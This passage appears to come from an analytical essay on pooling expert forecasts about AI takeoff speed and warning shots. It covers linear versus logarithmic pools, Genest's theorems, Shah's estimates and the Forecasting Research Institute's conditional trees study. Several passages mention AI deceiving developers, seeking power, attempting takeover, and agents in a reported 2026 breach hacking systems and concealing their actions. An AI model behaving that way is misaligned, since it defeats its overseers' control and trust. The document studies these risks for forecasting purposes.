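The averaged table gives a warning shot an 82% chance in a gradual takeoff and an 18% chance in a fast one. Although A and B believe there is no link between takeoff speed and warning shots, these figures are close to the 80% and 20% of the forecaster in the illustrative table, who believed in a strong link. According to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013), the statistician Udny Yule noticed as early as 1903 that averaging can hide an independence everyone accepts.

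The link in the averaged table has two possible sources:

covariance in the average = average covariance within experts + covariance between experts' marginals

For A and B, this is 0 + 0.16, and for the panel of C, D, E and F, it is 0.12 + 0. The second panel's averaged table is 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37, which is close to the first panel's. Readers who saw only the averages could not tell a panel that agrees only on independence from one that unanimously believes in a strong link.

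Multiplying the averaged marginals preserves the experts' shared belief in independence but loses another point on which they agree. A and B both give an 18% chance that exactly one of the two events will happen (0.09 + 0.09), and the product raises this to 50%. No compromise with both marginals strictly between 10% and 90% can preserve both the independence and the 18%.

A and B would also both expect the multiplied table to be less accurate than the averaged one. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in the four cells. Each expert would expect the averaged table's penalty to be 0.32 above the lowest they could expect, and the multiplied table's to be 0.42 above it. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) gives a general theorem behind this. If a group's probabilities are not a linear pool of its members' probabilities, every member can agree that some other set would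 probably be more accurate.

The averaged table is also the right one for calculating the group's average risk estimate. With the first set of catastrophe probabilities (5%, 10%, 20% and 40%), A's overall risk is 7.15% and B's is 35.15%, so the average is 21.15%. The averaged table gives 21.15%, while the multiplied table gives 18.75%.

### Should the group keep a shared belief in independence?

The philosopher Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that a linear pool can link events that every expert considers independent. He regarded this as a serious defect, because he thought people usually have theoretical reasons for judging events independent. For two experts who both accept independence, the size of the link created is

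weight of A × weight of B × difference on takeoff × difference on warnings

or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It disappears only if one expert gets all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events.

*Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1983) shows that linear pools are not the only methods that can fail to preserve independence. It considers methods that calculate the group's probability for each basic outcome from the experts' probabilities for that outcome alone, and that give an outcome zero if every expert does. With three or more outcomes, the only such method that always preserves independence is to copy one expert's answers.

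Lehrer and Wagner concluded that the group should give up preserving independence, because it is often an accident of the numbers. For example, someone who gives probabilities to the horses in a race may find that "a or b wins" is independent of "b or c wins", but is unlikely to care. They allowed exceptions, such as repeated trials, where people have a reason to assume independence in advance. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, similarly suggest preserving independence only if it reflects the causal structure of the problem.

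Takeoff speed and warning shots could be such an exception, because experts who think incidents depend on capability rather than elapsed time have a causal reason to treat the two as independent. If the whole panel thinks this, a reader who sees only the averaged table will miss that the experts agree on independence.

A logarithmic pool can preserve it. Instead of adding the experts' probabilities for each cell and dividing, the organiser takes their geometric mean and then rescales the cells to add up to 1. With equal weights, the first cell for A and B is

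√(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09

The other three cells also come to 0.09, so rescaling makes all four 0.25. This matches the multiplied table only because A and B are mirror images. If B had given each event a 50% chance, the logarithmic pool would have given each 75%, whereas averaging would have given 70%. For a single event, a logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets as averaging the amount of evidence each expert has.

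If every expert considers two yes-or-no events independent, the logarithmic pool keeps them independent when the survey covers only those two events, but it may not when the survey includes more. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more possible outcomes, a method can preserve every independence the experts agree on only if it copies one expert or lets the ratio between two outcomes' pooled probabilities depend on the experts' views of other outcomes. Pennock and Wellman show that a logarithmic pool can make two causes dependent even when all the experts consider them independent, if both causes affect a third event.

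For example, suppose two experts both give a gradual takeoff and hard alignment a 50% chance each, and consider them independent. They disagree only about how likely a warning shot is if takeoff is gradual and alignment is hard. One expects badly aligned AIs to misbehave openly in that case and says 90%, while the other expects them to hide and says 10%. Both say 50% in every other case. A logarithmic pool over all eight combinations of takeoff, alignment and warning shot lowers the chance of a gradual takeoff from 50% to 44%. It also makes hard alignment less likely in a gradual takeoff (38%) than in a fast one (50%). The geometric mean is low where experts disagree strongly, so the pool gives less probability to a gradual takeoff with hard alignment. A linear pool would have kept both 50% figures and the independence.

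For the same reason, the results of a logarithmic pool can depend on how finely the organiser divides the severity scale. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Their pooled chance of no rain is 50% if the table has one row for rain, and slightly higher if it has two. A worse problem is that if one expert rounds the chance of a failed takeover attempt to zero, the group's chance will also be zero, whatever the other experts think.

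### Combining before or after a warning shot

Suppose a warning shot now happens. The organiser could update the averaged table, which gives a gradual takeoff a probability of 0.41 / 0.50 = 82%. Alternatively, A and B could update their own tables before the organiser averages them. Both consider the events independent, so A stays at 90% and B at 10%, and their average is 50%.

The difference comes from the weights. By Bayes' rule, updating the averaged table multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the warning shot, then rescales:

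A's new weight = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

B's weight falls to 0.1, and the pooled probability becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The group becomes much more confident of a gradual takeoff, even though both experts think the warning shot has no bearing on takeoff speed. This happens because the organiser has, in effect, treated the warning shot as evidence about which expert to trust.

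Elkin and Pettigrew think such a shift can be reasonable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horse racing. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. When they learn that Sugar won, it seems natural to give Daniel more weight in forecasting today's race, because he now has the better record.

Whether A deserves the same treatment depends on why A expected a warning shot. If A's two forecasts come from one detailed picture of how AI will develop, A's success on warnings is a reason to trust the rest of that picture. If A expects more accidents in every industry, that success is little evidence of good judgement about takeoff speed. The organiser might then prefer to raise A's weight for warnings alone, but Dietrich and List point out that giving experts different weights for different events can produce probabilities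 that do not add up correctly.

The shift in A's weight from 50% to 90% is also large because A and B disagreed so sharply about how likely an incident like the Hugging Face breach was. If A had given it a 90% chance and B 60%, A's weight would have risen only to 60%, and the pooled probability of a gradual takeoff to 58%.

An organiser who wants to report what the experts believe now should ask them again and average the new answers using the original weights. If B has moved towards A's view because A predicted the event, raising A's weight as well would count the same evidence twice.

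A logarithmic pool avoids the choice because it gives 50% in either order. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only formula for which the order never matters, provided that the experts agree on how likely the new evidence is under each hypothesis. In this example, the hypotheses are the four cells, and the evidence rules out the two without a warning shot. Dietrich and List add that the order matters in practice because someone could influence the group's forecast by choosing when to release information.

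However, no method has every attractive property. Genest also proved that no pool can meet all four of these conditions:

- The order of pooling and updating makes no difference.
- Merging cells before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.
- If all the experts give the same table, the group's table is the same too.
- No single expert decides everything.

Some statisticians doubt that this matters much. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports their argument that a pooled distribution need not behave like one person's belief, because nobody actually holds it.

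Dietrich and List recommend logarithmic pools when the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If each has private evidence, any average can be too cautious. For example, suppose two employees of different AI companies each start at 50% for a gradual takeoff and reach 80% because of separate internal results. Each set of results multiplies the odds by 4, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Linear and logarithmic pools would both give 80%. Most arguments about takeoff are public, so experts' evidence overlaps heavily, and multiplying the odds for each expert in this way would usually make the combined forecast too confident.

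The linear pool is the better default for a published survey. It preserves the average risk estimate, still works when an expert gives an outcome zero probability, and doesn't depend on how finely the organiser divides the severity scale. It should not be the only result reported, though, because it mixes the links that experts see between takeoff speed and warning shots with correlations that come from disagreement between the experts.

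### What to ask and what to publish

The organiser should put both questions to the same people and keep each person's answers together. Suppose a survey published two experts' probabilities for a gradual takeoff, 90% and 10%, separately from their probabilities for a warning shot, also 90% and 10%. Readers could not tell whether the expert who expected a gradual takeoff also expected a warning shot. Even if each expert treated the events as independent, the average probability of both would be 41% if the same expert gave both 90% answers, but 9% if not. A platform where different people forecast each question has the same problem.

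Each expert's joint table should be public, under a respondent number if the expert wants to stay anonymous. Readers can then calculate how much of the link between takeoff speed and warning shots in the averaged table comes from links in the individual tables, and how much comes from disagreement between experts. They can also try other weights and update the tables after an incident.

Averaging the conditional tables entry by entry is no substitute for averaging the joint tables. For A and B, it would put the probability of a warning shot at 50% whatever the takeoff speed, and give 25% again. The result can also depend on which event the tables are conditional on. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts' averaged answers give a 30% probability of both events if the tables are conditional on one event and 33% if they are conditional on the other. Averaging their joint tables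 gives 36%.

Averaging the conditional answers within one type of takeoff is still useful. In the averaged joint table, the chance of a warning shot in a fast takeoff depends mostly on B's answer, because B gave a fast takeoff 90% and A gave it only 10%. An organiser who wants every expert's opinion of that case to count equally can report the plain average separately, as long as nobody multiplies it by the average probability of a fast takeoff.

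Medians cause similar trouble, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Here are three more invented experts:

| | Gradual takeoff | Warning shot, if gradual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert G | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Expert H | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Expert I | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Median | 50% | 60% | 18% |

The organiser should multiply each expert's own answers first and summarise the results afterwards. Multiplying the first two medians gives 30% for a gradual takeoff with a warning shot, but multiplying each expert's answers separately gives a median of 18% and an average of 25%. Medians of the separate cells also may not add up to 100%. For example, if three experts were each certain of a different cell, the median of every cell would be zero.

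## What have forecasters and surveys said so far?

The closest published substitutes for expert-completed joint tables of takeoff speed and warning shots are a few personal estimates from online debates and two small studies by the Forecasting Research Institute. They contain useful numbers about warning shots, but few of those numbers come with a stated assumption about takeoff speed.

### Shah's estimates

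In his debate with Hubinger and Kokotajlo, Rohin Shah gave separate probabilities for warning shots of increasing severity. Kokotajlo had suggested this because he thought they had been talking past each other.

| Warning shot | Shah's probability |
|---|---|
| Some actual damage, but mostly bad publicity or lost trust | 95% |
| Harm comparable to things the law punishes | 90% |
| Lots of damage and huge news | 60% |
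| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

These categories closely match the four severity levels. Shah also had a milder category for incidents that surprise nobody and barely make anyone more careful, and he said such incidents had already happened.

Shah's estimates assume that there is no discontinuity, since that was the case he and Kokotajlo disagreed about. They also assume that people have not solved the problem in practice by the time AIs capable of deliberately causing the damage in question are doing a significant amount of work. Without this second assumption, his estimates would have been lower, because people might solve the problem before any warning shot, or there might never have been a problem. He considered assuming instead that an existential catastrophe occurs, but that would also have lowered his estimates, because catastrophes are more likely when there are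 no warning shots.

The second assumption differs between rows. For the 60%, the problem must still be unsolved when AIs can cause major damage, and for the 20%, when they can attempt a takeover, which may be years later. Suppose the chance that it is still unsolved is 60% at the earlier point and 40% at the later one, and that there are no warning shots once people have solved it. The chance of major damage is then 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, and the chance of a failed takeover attempt is 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%. The 36%, rather than the 60%, is comparable to the 80% in the illustrative table, which also covered every gradual takeoff, including those where alignment is easy.

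Shah's estimates therefore apply only if there is no discontinuity, which isn't quite the same as a gradual takeoff, because a takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity. He agreed that a discontinuity would mean fewer warning shots but did not say how many fewer. If he had given a discontinuity a 20% chance, his overall probability of major damage, with the problem still unsolved, could have been between 48% (0.80 × 0.60) and 60%.

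He and Kokotajlo also said something about the reverse question. Shah thought that if warning shots don't happen, the reason is probably a discontinuity. Kokotajlo was fairly confident of the same thing, as long as even very minor incidents counted as warning shots. That qualification matters a lot. Suppose again that a discontinuity has a 20% chance, and that with one there is a 50% chance of minor damage and a 10% chance of major damage. Using Shah's numbers for the other case:

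| What fails to happen | Without a discontinuity | With a discontinuity | Chance there was a discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even minor damage | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 71% |
| Major damage | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 36% |

With these numbers, a complete absence of incidents would point to a discontinuity, but an absence of major ones would not.

The Hugging Face breach seems to match the event that Shah considered 90% likely. This counts only slightly in his favour, because a forecaster who had said 60% would also have been on the right side of 50%.

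### A 75% forecast from someone expecting a faster takeoff

In another online discussion, a forecaster put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%. Their view of takeoff speed was closer to Kokotajlo's "fast-ish" view than to Christiano's, but they still expected significant warning shots, with less time to react to them.

The forecaster wanted to know how likely warning shots were to save a world that would otherwise be doomed, and multiplied four rough guesses:

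- At least one warning shot happens: 75%
- People working on AI safety have a good plan for reacting to it: 50%
- They have enough influence to get the plan carried out: 35%
- The plan makes the difference between doom and a flourishing future: 5%

The product is about 0.66%, which the forecaster considered fairly high for something that could affect the outcome.

We can't conclude that people who expect a faster takeoff expect more warning shots by comparing the 75% with Shah's 60% for major damage. The forecaster did not say how severe a "significant" warning shot had to be. They also thought an incident might be useful even if it did not accurately represent what safety researchers feared most, so their standard may have been closer to the one for Shah's 90%. And the 75% is an overall probability, averaged across takeoff speeds according to how likely they thought each one was.

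Takeoff speed could affect the other three guesses as well. Multiplied together, they give a 0.875% chance that a warning shot saves the world if one happens. Suppose this is an average over two equally likely cases, 1.4% in a slower takeoff and 0.35% in a faster one, where people have less time. Suppose also that a warning shot has a 90% chance in the slower case and 60% in the faster one, which still averages 75%. The correct answer is then

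0.5 × 0.90 × 1.4% + 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.35% = 0.735%

instead of 0.66%. The difference arises because the takeoffs that produce more warnings also leave more time to use them.

### How the conditional trees study worked

The Metaculus series *Conditional Trees* grew out of a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a fall in the population below 5,000) by 2100. They then suggested events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability substantially.

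The institute turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and cut them to a shortlist, partly by having eight superforecasters spend about a minute answering each one. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts each answered a random selection from the shortlist, so only four to six of them rated any one question.

The study scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction they would expect the answer to remove. If p is the person's present estimate of the risk and q is their estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

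D(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The score averages D over the two possible answers and divides by the person's total uncertainty at the start:

score = [P(yes) × D(q if yes) + P(no) × D(q if no)] / [−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

A score of 100% would mean that the answer settles whether AI will cause extinction. One superforecaster put the risk at 0.1%, gave a particular event a 0.5% chance, and would have raised the risk to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's total risk therefore depended on the event (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005), and without it the risk would fall to about 0.05%. The score is

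(0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015) / 0.0079 ≈ 25%

The event was a warning shot, and this one answer had a large effect on the results.

### The three warning-shot questions

Three questions on the shortlist had "warning shot" in their titles. One was about AI shutting many people out of something important by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens from voting. Another was about an AI deceiving its developers or users by 2030. The third was about developers trying to disable an expensive AI by 2050 because it had sought power, for example by hacking, seizing computing resources or copying itself.

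| | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: change in risk | Superforecasters: score | Experts: chance of event | Experts: change in risk | Experts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shut out, by 2030 | 16% | × 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | × 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deceptive AI, by 2030 | 32% | × 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | × 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | × 1.4 | 3.00% |

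All the figures are averages. The question about people being shut out had the highest score of any 2030 question in both groups, but among the superforecasters this was almost entirely due to the person in the worked example. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, and their estimates of the risk barely moved on average. The person in the worked example had scored only 1.8% on the same question about two months earlier, when they answered it in a minute. Across all the 2030 questions, the scores from quick and careful answers had a correlation of 0.03, so the ranking could easily have come out differently.

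The questions also cover a wide range of severity. The one on deception could resolve yes if a top AI company reported that its own system had behaved deceptively, even if nobody was harmed. Such an incident would fall below the lowest severity level. The question about people being shut out could describe major public harm, but it doesn't require a failure, because a government that deliberately used AI to cut 10% of its people off from the internet for three months would also satisfy it.

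Events in 2026 may already have answered some of these questions. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents tried to conceal their actions and an investigation followed, which probably satisfies the deception question. Their hacking would satisfy much of the power-seeking question, although people could dispute whether OpenAI's efforts to contain the agents count as trying to disable the AI.

The experts gave the two 2030 events about twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This does not show that the experts expected a more gradual takeoff, because someone who expects powerful AI soon has reason to expect more incidents by 2030, whatever happens afterwards. Forecasts with a fixed deadline don't separate when takeoff begins from how long it lasts.

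### What the study asked about takeoff

The institute wanted interviewees with all four combinations of short or long timelines and high or low risk estimates. Short timelines meant less than 30 years to AI that matches people or transforms the world, and high risk meant more than a 10% chance of extinction. The institute did not directly ask interviewees for their timelines. McCaslin and colleagues say only that the interviews generally suggested people with shorter timelines thought the risk was higher.

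That observation is about timelines and extinction risk, not takeoff speed and warning shots. It also comes from a sample that the institute recruited through recommendations from its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts gave an extinction risk above 10%. If the institute had recruited equal numbers of people for each of the four combinations of short or long timelines and high or low risk, the correlation would have been zero by design.

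Some of the 75 questions were about explosive economic growth, the study's closest topic to takeoff speed. One was whether, by 2070, the world economy would grow by more than 70% over three years. That is almost exactly the growth rate in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but the question would also resolve as yes in a fast takeoff. Another required 15% growth in one year in the United States or the European Union by 2030, plus a large increase in software's share of the American economy. A third combined very fast growth with falling well-being. None of the three reached the shortlist.

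Forecasting platforms had a similar gap, with many more questions about AI progress than about what could go wrong. When the institute sorted 265 existing AI questions by topic, 48% of the labels it assigned were for AI capabilities and investment, and 7% were for harms caused by AI.

### Sixteen combinations

The institute collected joint forecasts, but not about takeoff. It chose four of the questions the superforecasters had found most informative. Two were about warning shots, one for people being shut out and one for power-seeking. The other two were whether small groups would be able to make extinction-level pathogens and whether AI would kill more than a million people without an effective response.

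Seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions, and estimated the risk of extinction if that combination came true. Their probabilities had to add up to 100%, and they could see the overall extinction risk their answers implied.

That overall risk averaged 0.94%. It would rise to about 10%, or 10.7 times as high, if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did. If the pathogen and mass-death questions both resolved as yes, regardless of the other two, it would be 6.21%. The group gave a 2.82% probability that both would resolve as yes.

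The average had been 0.25% in the main survey. Two people accounted for the rise, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have reacted to events in the intervening months, or may have changed their minds after thinking through the combinations. If the second explanation is right, asking people for a joint forecast can change the beliefs it is supposed to measure.

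### Does a warning shot raise or lower the risk?

In a diagram in the study, the experts' estimated risk of extinction rises from about 17% to about 32% if AI shuts people out by 2030. The 32% is a calculation by the institute, not an average of what the experts said about that case. Because different experts had answered different questions, the institute took the whole group's average risk of 17% and multiplied it by 1.9, the average change among those who answered this question.

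This method can exaggerate a change. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 30% and would not change it after a warning shot, while another puts it at 4% and would triple it to 12%. Multiplying their average risk of 17% by their average multiplier of 2 gives 34%, but their actual estimates after a warning shot would average 21%.

A reader asked the institute why a warning shot would raise the risk, when it might make politicians and AI companies take the danger seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that those who did might by chance have been unusually pessimistic about how society would react. It also thought this kind of warning shot might not provoke a useful reaction, or might be especially hard to recover from. The expert who suggested the event had described one where people responded badly, but the final question left out that response.

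The Forecasting Research Institute also pointed out that another of its studies, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), had found the opposite. In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. One of their questions was about "escalating warning shots", in which AI killed many people or did a lot of damage. The worried group said such events would lower their estimate of the risk, mainly because people would start taking the danger seriously. Many of this group were also among the experts in the conditional trees study.

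The same project provides some evidence that public attention can have this effect. The worried group's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had become more interested in AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

### Could assumptions about takeoff explain the difference?

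The institute's explanations may be enough, given how few people answered. But respondents could have imagined different takeoffs when they read the two questions. "Escalating" warning shots suggest a series of worsening disasters with time to react between them, which is easiest to picture in a gradual takeoff. An AI that controls bank accounts or voting across a whole country by 2030 suggests AI became powerful very quickly.

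To see how much this could matter, suppose an expert thinks a gradual takeoff is 70% likely and puts the risk of catastrophe at 7% if takeoff is gradual and 40% if it is fast. The overall risk is then 17%. Suppose also that the expert thinks warning shots don't change the risk once the takeoff speed is known. The chances in the first two columns are invented.

| | Chance if gradual | Chance if fast | Gradual takeoff, after the event | Risk, after the event |
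|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts people out by 2030 | 10% | 60% | 28% | 31% |
| Escalating warning shots | 60% | 10% | 93% | 9% |

The expert would nearly double their risk estimate after one event and nearly halve it after the other. In this example, the events are evidence about which kind of takeoff is under way and don't affect what happens next.

Nobody knows whether the respondents reasoned like this, but another question in the conditional trees study shows that people can read unstated assumptions about AI progress into a question. It asked whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070. If the answer was yes, the experts' estimates of the risk rose by half on average, while the superforecasters' estimates fell by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without an aligned system would probably have no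 artificial general intelligence at all.

The institute could test the explanation by asking the same people how likely a gradual takeoff would be after each type of warning shot. If their answers barely differed, takeoff assumptions could not account for much of the disagreement between the two studies.

### Has anyone measured the link?

None of these studies measured how strongly people link takeoff speed to warning shots. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* came fairly close, because the same participants considered both warning shots and the pace of the transition to powerful AI. The median participants in the worried and sceptical groups both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important types of mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics'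 was 2450.

This suggests, but does not prove, that many sceptics expect an extremely long takeoff. The two medians may come from different people, and AI could become far more capable than humans without displacing them. The Forecasting Research Institute said it still needed to explain the sceptics' gap between powerful AI and displacement. It also said it did not know how its near-term questions were correlated, so it could not tell how people would react if several of the events happened together.

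The larger surveys also did not collect forecasts of takeoff speed, warning shots, and the link between them from the same people. LEAP did not tie its question about major harm to its scenarios, MIT FutureTech did not ask about takeoff, and the AI Futures Project does not forecast incidents. Another survey may have collected all three.

The belief that gradualists expect warning shots and people who expect a fast takeoff do not is therefore a reasonable inference from essays and debates, since Shah and Kokotajlo both stated part of the link explicitly. But people who write such essays may have stronger or more consistent views than most experts, and the forecaster who leaned towards a faster takeoff but still said 75% is an exception to the pattern. These sources are not enough to tell whether a typical expert would put the chance of a warning shot 10 or 60 percentage points higher in a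 gradual takeoff than in a fast one.

Measuring this would be difficult but possible. Forecasters in the conditional trees study often began with inconsistent probabilities, such as an overall risk of 1% and a 50% chance of an event that would raise it to 4%, which together imply an overall risk of at least 2%. The institute's survey checked for such mistakes and asked people to correct them. The seven superforecasters who completed the later exercise gave probabilities for 16 combinations, and a joint table with three types of takeoff and five levels of harm would need only 15.
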